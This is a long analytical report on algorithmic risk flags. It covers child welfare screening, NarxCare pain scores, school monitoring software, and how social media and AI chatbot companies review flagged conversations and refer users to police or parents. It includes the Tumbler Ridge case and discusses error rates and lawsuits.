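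The case became famous because of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Robin Frank, the family's lawyer at the time, said that when the parents asked what they could do to get their daughter back, a caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Frank heard this from the parents. The account also conflicts with the county's rule, described in Ho and Burke's *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (2023), that neither the investigating caseworker nor the family may know the score.

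If a caseworker did say this, it matters beyond one family, because the county relies on that rule to keep scores from influencing removals. But the county has not disclosed the Hackneys' score, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether the caseworker had seen it, was guessing or was misquoted.

Even a very high score may have changed little, because screeners would probably have investigated a report about a malnourished baby in a hospital whatever the score. The evidence in the family's lawsuit concerns people's judgments much more than the model. According to Ward, the lawsuit alleges that a nurse told the caseworker she would not send the child home because "they all seem to have disabilities". A supervisor's application for emergency custody also mentioned the parents' apparent intellectual disabilities. The case is therefore much better evidence that professionals treated disabled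 parents as dangerous than that an algorithm caused them to do so.

The tool could still reinforce that treatment in other cases. It has at various times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as receipt of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. The county told Ho and Burke that such data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents "may also have a need for additional supports and services". It added that it had updated the model several times and sometimes removed disability data. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that left out parents' mental health and substance use.

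The county's answer is weak because the county predicts removal rather than harm. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that disabled parents are overrepresented in the system although there is no evidence that they harm their children more often. If agencies remove children from disabled parents too readily, disability will predict removal accurately without predicting harm. The county also promises support, but according to Maggie Coleman, the lawyer who brought the Hackneys' suit, it provided no services for five months after taking their daughter, despite early court orders for evaluations and parenting coaches.

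Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department in October 2022, one of several about the tool, and says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have published any findings. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless child removals, wrote in April 2026 that it did not know whether the investigation was continuing but doubted that it was.

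The Hackneys sued the county and several of its staff, but not the tool, in February 2024, weeks after a family court judge allowed the county to seek a permanent placement with the foster parents. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reports that the foster parents adopted the girl, although Ward said a custody hearing was still to come that May. The county does not comment on pending litigation. By April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the suit, according to NCCPR. The ruling lets the family pursue its claims but does not establish that they are true.

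### Patients refused painkillers

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was in severe pain at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of the score. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports her case and explains that the score came from NarxCare, Bamboo Health's software for analyzing state records of controlled prescriptions.

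NarxCare gives each patient three Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, which rank the patient's use of those drugs against that of other people in the same state's records. It also gives a separate Overdose Risk Score, from 000 to 999, which comes from a regression on ten features of the prescription record. According to KFF Health News, the inputs include the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies and the doses.

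Amirault said the nurse practitioner cited her Narx Score, which describes how much of a drug someone has received and does not estimate danger. She had several painful conditions and needed a new hip, so she had probably received a lot of painkillers and may have seen many doctors. She told KFF Health News that being sick and having surgery seemed to count against her. A clinician has good reason to check such a patient's record before prescribing more, but the score alone is a poor reason to refuse.

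Bamboo Health agrees with that last point. Its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* tells clinicians not to use anything in the software as the sole justification for giving or withholding a drug. It also denies that the product stigmatizes patients, and advises anyone wrongly refused medication to speak to their clinician, the state's prescription monitoring program or the medical board, though none of these would have been much help to someone in pain that afternoon.

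The company is less convincing about what its overdose score means. In its answers, it says the score "does not predict whether a patient will experience an unintentional overdose death" and only compares a patient's record with those of people who died that way. Yet in an earlier press release, Bamboo Health's president praised the software for helping clinicians "assess a patient's risk of unintentional overdose death". A busy clinician who sees a high number labeled "Overdose Risk Score" will almost certainly read it as a prediction.

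That press release promoted a study of 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. The researchers, who had no relationship with the company, considered the Narx Score a useful first screen for opioid misuse. Their finding supports using the score to decide whom to question further, but it does not show what happens to patients whom clinicians then turn away.

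*Fighting Addiction or Denying Care?* summarizes reporting by Wired in which several other patients said doctors had refused them care or dropped them after mistakenly high scores. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has also warned that prescription monitoring data have led practices to dismiss patients, which can leave their pain untreated. The warning makes it unlikely that these complaints are isolated, although it covers monitoring data in general and gives no count of people affected by NarxCare scores. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare.

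Patients also cannot easily find out why they scored as they did. They can request their prescription records from the state but cannot open NarxCare, and the company behind it, Bamboo Health, gives details of its inputs and weights to clients but not to the public. Because of this secrecy, even basic facts are disputed. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, asserts that the company admits using court records and histories of sexual trauma, while Bamboo Health insists that NarxCare has never contained such data. A petition described in Pain News Network's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* asked the Food and Drug Administration to order a recall.

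In the Veterans Health Administration's trial of opioid case reviews, a high score led a team of clinicians to re-examine a patient's whole treatment, and fewer patients died. In Amirault's case, the conversation ended once staff saw the score. Both systems were meant to prevent overdoses, and the contrast is a reason to judge a risk score by what staff have to do after they see it.

### Alerts from school accounts

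Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Lurye (2025) obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

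A third of the alerts were worth attention, which is a much better rate than suicide models achieve, but the two rates measure different things. An alert could count as a real issue even if nobody was about to come to harm. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If it had detected 60 in those ten months, they would make up 5 percent of the alerts.

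According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material before schools receive it, so the false alarms in Lawrence had presumably passed a human reviewer. Current and former students allege in a 2025 lawsuit that outside contractors do the checking. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports that the students accuse the district of searching everyone's work without suspicion, and that district leaders declined to comment.

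Some false alarms were minor for the students, though not always easy to correct. Officials called members of a photography class to the principal's office because the software had supposedly detected nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from their accounts, so the students could show that the alarm was false only because some had kept copies. Natasha Torkzaban, then a student, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

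For other students, a flag led to police involvement. In August 2023, classmates at a Tennessee middle school teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked in an online chat what she was doing on Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her family says officers interrogated and strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

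Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. Under such a law, staff who receive an alert have little freedom to decide that a child was joking, so software that finds more careless remarks will tend to get more children reported to the police.

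Alerts can also lead to involuntary hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, whose schools have over 100,000 students, Gaggle sent the district's safety program nearly 500 alerts in four years, and 72 hospitalizations followed, about one for every seven alerts. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and unhelpful. Some of the 72 may have been in serious danger, but the figures do not show how many. There is evidence that hospitalization harmed judgment-call patients in Allegheny County. Those patients were adults, but the evidence is still a reason for Florida's schools to find out what happened to these children afterwards.

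Educators say the software has saved lives, and some of them may well be right. But a student who would have died without an alert and a student who was never going to act look the same in the school's records, because both are alive. Privacy also prevents schools from publishing the details outsiders would need to judge their best cases. Anne Costello, a Lawrence school board member, defended the monitoring as a trade-off "for the greater good". That is a reasonable way to frame the decision, but nobody has measured the benefit.

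Monitoring affects far more students than those who are arrested. The Seattle Times and Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, about 10 percent of the district's enrollment. At an arts school in the district it flagged about one in four, perhaps because students there do more creative writing. Bryn, a student at the school, had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe but thought it "can be a bit much".

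An alert leaves a record even when nothing comes of it. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for information about its monitoring, the district inadvertently gave them almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The Seattle Times and Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* explains that the files had no password, so anyone with the link could have read them. The system meant to protect students could therefore have exposed what they confided in private documents.

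### Feeling marked and staying away from help

The cases contain strong evidence that other people treated flagged individuals as dangerous, but much less that anyone came to believe the label. McDaniel, Amirault and the Hackneys all rejected what others had concluded about them. They describe anger, grief and isolation, which are serious harms but different from accepting that one is a violent man, an addict or a bad parent. Pain patients told KFF Health News that they felt stigmatized, which can also mean that they resented how others saw them. The Tennessee girl may have come closer to blaming herself. Her mother recalls her saying afterwards, "I thought you hated me," because she had not known why her parents were absent.

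Some people worry about being flagged without knowing whether any system has flagged them. Charity Chandler-Cole runs a charity for foster children in Los Angeles and sits on a county commission for children. She entered foster care as a teenager after she was arrested for shoplifting underwear for her sister. Social workers later visited her over a false report that someone had thrown a grand piano at her nephew. She told the Associated Press she worries that all this could count against her in the county's algorithm, including an offense that a court has since expunged.

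Her fear may be partly mistaken, since the developers say they left criminal history out of the Los Angeles model, but a parent who cannot see their score cannot find that out. The fear had a firmer basis in Allegheny County. HRDAG (2023), the data analysis group that worked on the American Civil Liberties Union's audit, objected that the tool's predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, because some predictors recorded whether something had ever happened.

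Whether people start to see themselves as a forecast describes them matters most for programs that disclose the forecast. Clinicians in REACH VET, for example, tell veterans that their risk of suicide is raised, although very few of these veterans will die by suicide. Some may feel relieved that someone has noticed how bad things are, while others may find the prediction hard to forget. Case reports cannot show which reaction is more common. To find out, researchers would have to ask veterans how they see themselves before and after the clinician's call, and compare their answers with those of similar veterans who received no call.

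The evidence that flags drive people away from help is a little better. Bev Schechtman, vice president of a group for pain patients, told KFF Health News that some people who cannot get prescriptions have turned to illegal sources. Street drugs carry a much higher risk of overdose than a supervised prescription, so refusing these patients could cause the deaths that the scores are meant to prevent. However, her account is secondhand, and it describes patients who had lost access to prescriptions, not patients who chose to avoid doctors.

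In the summer of 2020, The Verge's reporter brought McDaniel together with Charles Perry, one of the men who had come to his door in 2013. Perry had served time in federal prison and now helps people leave violent lives, often without pay. He offered to help McDaniel find work or training. McDaniel refused, partly because a job at $12 an hour would not solve his family's problems. He also said he could not trust anyone connected to the system that had put him on the list. If the model's prediction about him was correct, the first visit had made one of the people most in need of help less willing to accept it.

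The Hackneys' case could also lead other disabled parents to delay medical care. The Hackneys took their sick baby to the hospital on a doctor's advice, and she was taken from them within a month. A parent who hears that might wait another day before seeking treatment for a child who won't eat, and a day's delay can harm a dehydrated infant. None of the parents in these reports describes having waited, but anyone who did would be unlikely to admit it, since the delay could itself count as neglect.

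Students have a similar reason to be careful. If the words "mental health" in a college essay can trigger an alert, a depressed teenager may decide to keep such thoughts off a school account, where a counselor might have seen them. Yet Chele Pierce, a counselor at a Vancouver high school, values even the less serious alerts because they let her meet students she doesn't know and start building relationships with them. Both effects could occur in the same school, and a district could learn which is larger by introducing monitoring in some schools before others and counting how many students in each go to a counselor on their own.

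## The record of online platforms and AI assistants

Lurye could get Lawrence's alert records from a public school district, but private companies decide what to release about the users they scan. Most of what outsiders know about platforms and AI assistants comes from company announcements, lawsuits and the few cases that reached the news. Two older programs that searched social media posts for signs of suicide risk faced many of the problems that AI companies now have.

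### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free Twitter tool called Radar on October 29, 2014. Its algorithm searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases that might indicate distress. According to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, these included "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, with advice on offering support.

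In its history of the tool, Samaritans lists the objection that nobody notified the people whose tweets the tool scanned or asked for their consent. The charity had relied on a 2013 study that found an association between rates of worrying tweets and suicide rates. This group-level evidence does not show whether a particular tweet identifies a person in danger.

Twitter users with experience of mental illness began the campaign against Radar and then brought in experts on privacy and law, according to TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users*. They said people would stop writing openly about how they felt. Petitioners pointed out that stalkers and bullies would also learn from the alerts when their targets were "especially down". Others mocked the tool's false positives. Samaritans suspended Radar nine days after launching it, apologized,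 closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

Nine days was too short to find out whether Radar helped or hurt anyone, so the critics' warnings were also forecasts. But some of the critics were people Samaritans wanted to protect, and they were well placed to know whether they would censor themselves. The tweets were already public, but Radar added a prompt to look at someone on a bad day. It sent the prompt to whoever had signed up to watch that person, whether or not the person wanted their help.

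### Facebook's suicide detection

In 2017, after several people had livestreamed their suicides, Facebook started using machine learning to find suicidal posts. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains the method. One set of classifiers scored the text of a post and the comments under it. Comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts, while "I'm here for you" suggested less urgency. A second model combined those scores with details such as the hour and the day of the week. If the result was high enough, a trained employee read the post and could show the user a list of helplines or, in serious cases, contact the local authorities.

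The first version flagged too many harmless posts to be useful, because people often write things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers improved it by training it on posts that other users had reported as suicidal but Facebook's reviewers had judged harmless. This taught the model to separate real distress from figures of speech, as the reviewers understood them. The reviewers' judgments were a proxy outcome, and Card does not describe any check of the flags against what users later did.

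The number of police visits grew quickly. In November 2017, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks in one month. In these checks, police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. A year later, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said the company had made 3,500 reports to emergency responders over 12 months, or about 10 a day. That total excluded the European Union, where Facebook had not deployed the system, and checks prompted by another user's report.

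Facebook did not disclose how many of the 3,500 people were in danger. When MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) raised the question, Davis replied that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the list of warning signs secret, but knowing the share of visits in which responders found an emergency would not help anyone evade the classifier. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", which implies that every referral was correct.

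The New York Times obtained four police reports on visits that Facebook had prompted. In one, according to Advisory Board's (2019) summary of the newspaper's investigation, officers made a woman go to a hospital for an examination although she told them she was not suicidal. Four reports are too few to establish how often this happened. The woman may have been hiding how she felt, as many suicidal people do, but in Allegheny County, involuntary hospitalization seems to have harmed the patients whom doctors disagreed about.

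Mason Marks, a health law scholar, told MPR News that users who feared a police visit might stop discussing suicide honestly. Ryan Calo, a law professor, expected companies to start by monitoring for harms that everyone agrees are terrible and then extend the monitoring to other harms, perhaps including violent crime. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has kept the program and made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025. This total seems to include cases that users reported, so it does not show how much the automated part of the program has grown.

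### How OpenAI responds to a flagged conversation

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, follows much the same steps as Facebook but has more possible responses. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Automated systems, including classifiers and models that reason about text, look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to colleagues for a fuller investigation against written criteria.

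OpenAI's next step depends on who seems to be in danger. If investigators see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It does not report users for self-harm, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. ChatGPT instead shows these users local helplines and encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI may also alert a parent or a chosen contact.

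OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's since the fall of 2025. If an automated system and a reviewer both detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message and push notification. It shares only what it thinks they need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the conversation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. Webull, an investors' news feed, lists eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual content among the newer alert topics. Together, these alerts are closer to general supervision than to an emergency warning.

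Adults can use Trusted Contact, a feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on May 7. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system finds a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to talk to the contact first. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm has come up in a worrying way, with a link to advice but no transcript.

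This corrects Radar's worst faults, because ChatGPT users choose who is told about them and can remove that person at any time, whereas Radar let the watcher choose whom to watch. But the feature protects only people who set it up in advance and have somebody to nominate, so it may miss the most isolated users. ChatGPT also warns the user before any human has reviewed the flag, so a false positive can worry or embarrass the user even if the reviewers dismiss it and nobody else finds out.

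Teenagers have much less say. Alerting a parent may bring help quickly, but the alert can also reach the person the teenager was complaining about, and a reviewer who has only the chat may not be able to tell whether it will.

### Age prediction

OpenAI also has to decide which users are children. In August 2026 it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. At the time it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Many teenagers do not give their real age, so a model uses behavior and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. Since an update announced in October, the model keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teen version at any time, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits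 on weapons and past mass attacks*.

OpenAI has not published a current error rate for this model. It has also not promised to include one in its planned safety reports (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Even a low rate would affect many people. Suppose 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults and 100 million are under 18. If the model misclassified 1 percent of the adults and 10 percent of the minors, 11 million adults would get the teen version and 10 million minors would get the adult one.

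A teenager whom the model classifies as an adult loses protections such as the limits on practical information about weapons. An adult misclassified as a teenager is subject to those limits, but can correct the mistake by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company. This requires the adult to hand over more personal information because of the model's error. Misclassified adults probably will not have their chats reported to a parent, since those alerts depend on linked accounts.

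### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Standard. According to Edelson, a law firm involved in the dispute, some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it (*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*).

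OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's rule at the time was to refer a user only for an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company says it found no credible or imminent planning. In a statement that Edelson quotes, OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced.

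On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, which she had once attended, and killed a teaching assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. More than two dozen other people were injured. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police with information about her account.

After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct line to Canadian police. She also described looser criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioral experts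 help with difficult cases. She wrote that the new criteria would lead OpenAI to refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

At least some of OpenAI's work with experts to loosen its criteria probably came before the shooting, since O'Leary dates it to "several months ago", although many accounts imply that the shooting prompted the change. If so, the company may have had a rule that covered Van Rootselaar before she attacked the school but no practice of applying new rules to old cases. O'Leary does not say whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had closed under the stricter standard.

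Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). They had also seized guns from the home within the previous two years and returned them after the owner petitioned. A report from OpenAI could have given them new information about her interest in shooting people, and might have made them or a court more reluctant to return the guns. It could also have led only to another visit like the earlier ones.

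OpenAI may even have been right that she had no imminent plan in June. US prosecutors, who charged an American man in October 2026 with helping her, allege that the two discussed preparations from November 2025 onward. Being right about this would not make the decision a good one, because someone with no imminent plan may still attack later. A rule that requires imminence will miss people who reveal the danger months ahead, when there is the most time to help them.

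Closing the account was a weak substitute for a referral. It was supposed to stop ChatGPT from assisting her, but it did nothing about the danger she posed offline. If the ban had worked, OpenAI would also have lost its only way to notice that she was getting worse.

She was 17 at the time, so under the policy OpenAI introduced in July 2026, a parent with a linked account would have received an alert. OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls, and her mother might never have linked the accounts even if it had. But the case shows that alerting a parent was a possible response between staying silent and contacting the police.

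People can also easily overrate the warning in hindsight. To judge the June decision fairly, one would need to know how many other users had written similar things and hurt nobody, and OpenAI has not released that number. If one in 1,000 such users would go on to kill eight people, and a police visit would prevent a tenth of those attacks, police would make 1,250 visits for each life saved. Many people would accept that if each visit were a calm conversation at the door, but they might not if the visits were like the one that ended with a 13-year-old in a Tennessee cell.

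### A threat reported to the FBI

OpenAI did make a referral in the spring of 2026, when a 25-year-old financial analyst who then worked for Goldman Sachs in Florida used ChatGPT to write about killing his former girlfriend. Huxiu gives the fullest account, drawing on the Palm Beach Post and an arrest warrant. The woman had ended the relationship by phone in March because she feared how he would react in person. She blocked him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers.

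He first discussed the relationship with ChatGPT, then wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He planned to wait with flowers in the parking lot of her gym, ask her to take him back, and shoot her and then himself if she refused. The automated system flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the records with the texts he had sent her and arrested him about six days after receiving the records.

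He pleaded guilty to three charges. The judge withheld a formal conviction, gave him eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and barred him from owning guns or contacting the woman. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm (OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026)). "Plausibly" is about right, because most people who write such things do not kill anyone, and the arrest made it impossible to learn whether he would have.

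There were other reasons to intervene besides that forecast. He had named a victim, a place and a method, which would probably have met even OpenAI's older criteria. The woman did not know about the threats, so she could not protect herself. The detectives also had other evidence, since he had been harassing her for weeks and she could describe his behavior. In Tumbler Ridge, as far as is publicly known, OpenAI had violent scenarios without a named target or date. The Florida case therefore shows that the process can work when a user spells out a plan, which is the easiest kind of case. It provides little evidence on whether looser criteria will identify people like Van Rootselaar without sending police to many harmless people.

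### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about one referral for every 6 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users, so the threshold is still high. Rijo points out that the company did not break the figure down by country or type of threat, or give the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals.

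OpenAI can publish detailed counts when it chooses to. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. The company therefore volunteered information to the police more often in three months than governments had requested content in the previous six months.

OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently that of the former Goldman Sachs analyst. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet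 and an order to stay away from his son.

The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, that is a serious problem, because a violent message may be a threat, part of a story or an answer to a question, and investigators often need the replies to tell which.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has made at least two referrals. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both, drawing on reports by the San Francisco Standard, Gizmodo and The Next Web. One Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic closed the account and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told the Standard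 he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him.

About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude at 5:10 in the morning that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

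Both referrals are easy to defend, since each user had named a target and claimed to have a gun. But Brinsa could not find a published threshold for either referral, or any description of who makes these decisions and how quickly. The four-day gap in the San Francisco case deserves an explanation, because four days is a long time to wait if Anthropic believed the threat. If staff spent that time checking the threat, it would be useful to know what they checked.

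The public can judge AI referrals only by these four cases, two from each company, and they are far from representative. One user pleaded guilty, one denies guilt, one faces trial and one says he was joking. Arrests are more likely to make the news than visits that find nothing, so the other referrals probably include a higher share of harmless users.

Meta is preparing to go further than OpenAI in suicide cases. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (July 2026) said the company was building a way to call emergency services when an adult or teenager seems at imminent risk of suicide in a conversation with Meta AI. Police could then come to the user's home. An OpenAI user in the same state would see a helpline number and might hear from a friend they had chosen. Neither company has released evidence that its approach prevents more deaths.

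Meta alerts parents who use its supervision tools if a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Employees read every flagged chat first, but they send the alert even when the teenager's meaning is unclear. Meta acknowledges that some parents will receive false alarms, and calls this approach "the right starting point". Whether it is right depends on how parents react to false alarms, which Meta says it will monitor.

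### Suicide alerts for 1.2 billion users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 1.8 million people a week. WIRED reported, based on the same set of estimates, that the messages of about 560,000 people a week might show possible mania or psychosis. That figure, which Court Watch quoted, dates from when ChatGPT had a third fewer users.

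Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 1.8 million and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.6 million people and wrongly flag 12 million, so only 12 percent of the flags would be right. It would miss the other 180,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal intent. The table shows how the result changes with the false positive rate. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works 40 hours a week.

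| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged each week | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 12% | 28,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 57% | 5,900 |
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 93% | 3,600 |

OpenAI's real detector is probably better than the one in the first row. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag 1.1 percent of all users, more than seven times the share that OpenAI reported. If the company got its estimate by counting flags, the false positive rate must have been below 0.15 percent. But it may have corrected the count, and a classifier accurate enough to estimate a total can still be wrong about many individuals.

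As the last column shows, even an almost perfect detector would require thousands of people to read conversations full time. But OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team. That is possible because only enrolled users' cases reach that stage, or because the threshold for review is much higher than "explicit signs", or both.

A correct flag here also means only that the conversation contains signs of suicidal intent, and very few of these people will die in the near future. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at about the rate of the general population, 0.01 percent a year, roughly 2,300 of them die each week. Even if all of them had first told ChatGPT of their intent, they would make up about one in 780 of the 1.8 million. The rest may still be in great distress, and many would welcome help. Showing all 1.8 million a helpline number is easy to justify if it does any good,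 but sending police to all of them would be reckless.

### Lawsuits over failures to act

In March 2026, the parents of a girl whom Van Rootselaar had critically wounded sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had known the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to Fortune (2026). Victims' families filed seven more suits in April. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one of those suits alleges OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase could be the name of a broad category rather than a finding that the shooter had a plan, and internal records should show which. Survivors filed another 30 suits in September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia's government, which had accused the company of a "documented failure to notify law enforcement" (Government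 of British Columbia, 2026), sued later that month.

OpenAI faces legal pressure beyond Tumbler Ridge. Before the September suits, people had filed more than 30 cases against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to NPR's count in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation and subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats by users and on reporting crimes, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

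In another suit, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI closed her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She says she also reported him, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. Police later arrested him on four felony charges involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, human review, which companies usually present as a protection against false positives, produced a false negative.

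Nearly all of this pressure pushes companies toward more referrals. A family whose child was killed knows what it has lost and can find a lawyer. Someone whom police visit over a misread story may never learn that a company reported them, and would have trouble proving much damage if they did. Huxiu notes that American law also lets companies voluntarily disclose users' data in an emergency but sets no standard for when they should. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has good reason to report doubtful cases, even if the reports do more harm than good.

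### Unpublished error rates and outcomes

| Program | Who receives the alert | Known number of alerts | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram suicide detection | Emergency services | Over 19,000 in 2025 | A few police reports |
| Meta AI, supervised teenagers | Parents | None published | None |
| ChatGPT, linked teenagers | Parents | None published | None |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | A person the user chose | None published | None |
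| ChatGPT, threats to others | Police | Over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 | Two cases in the news |
| Claude, threats to others | Police | None published | Two cases in the news |

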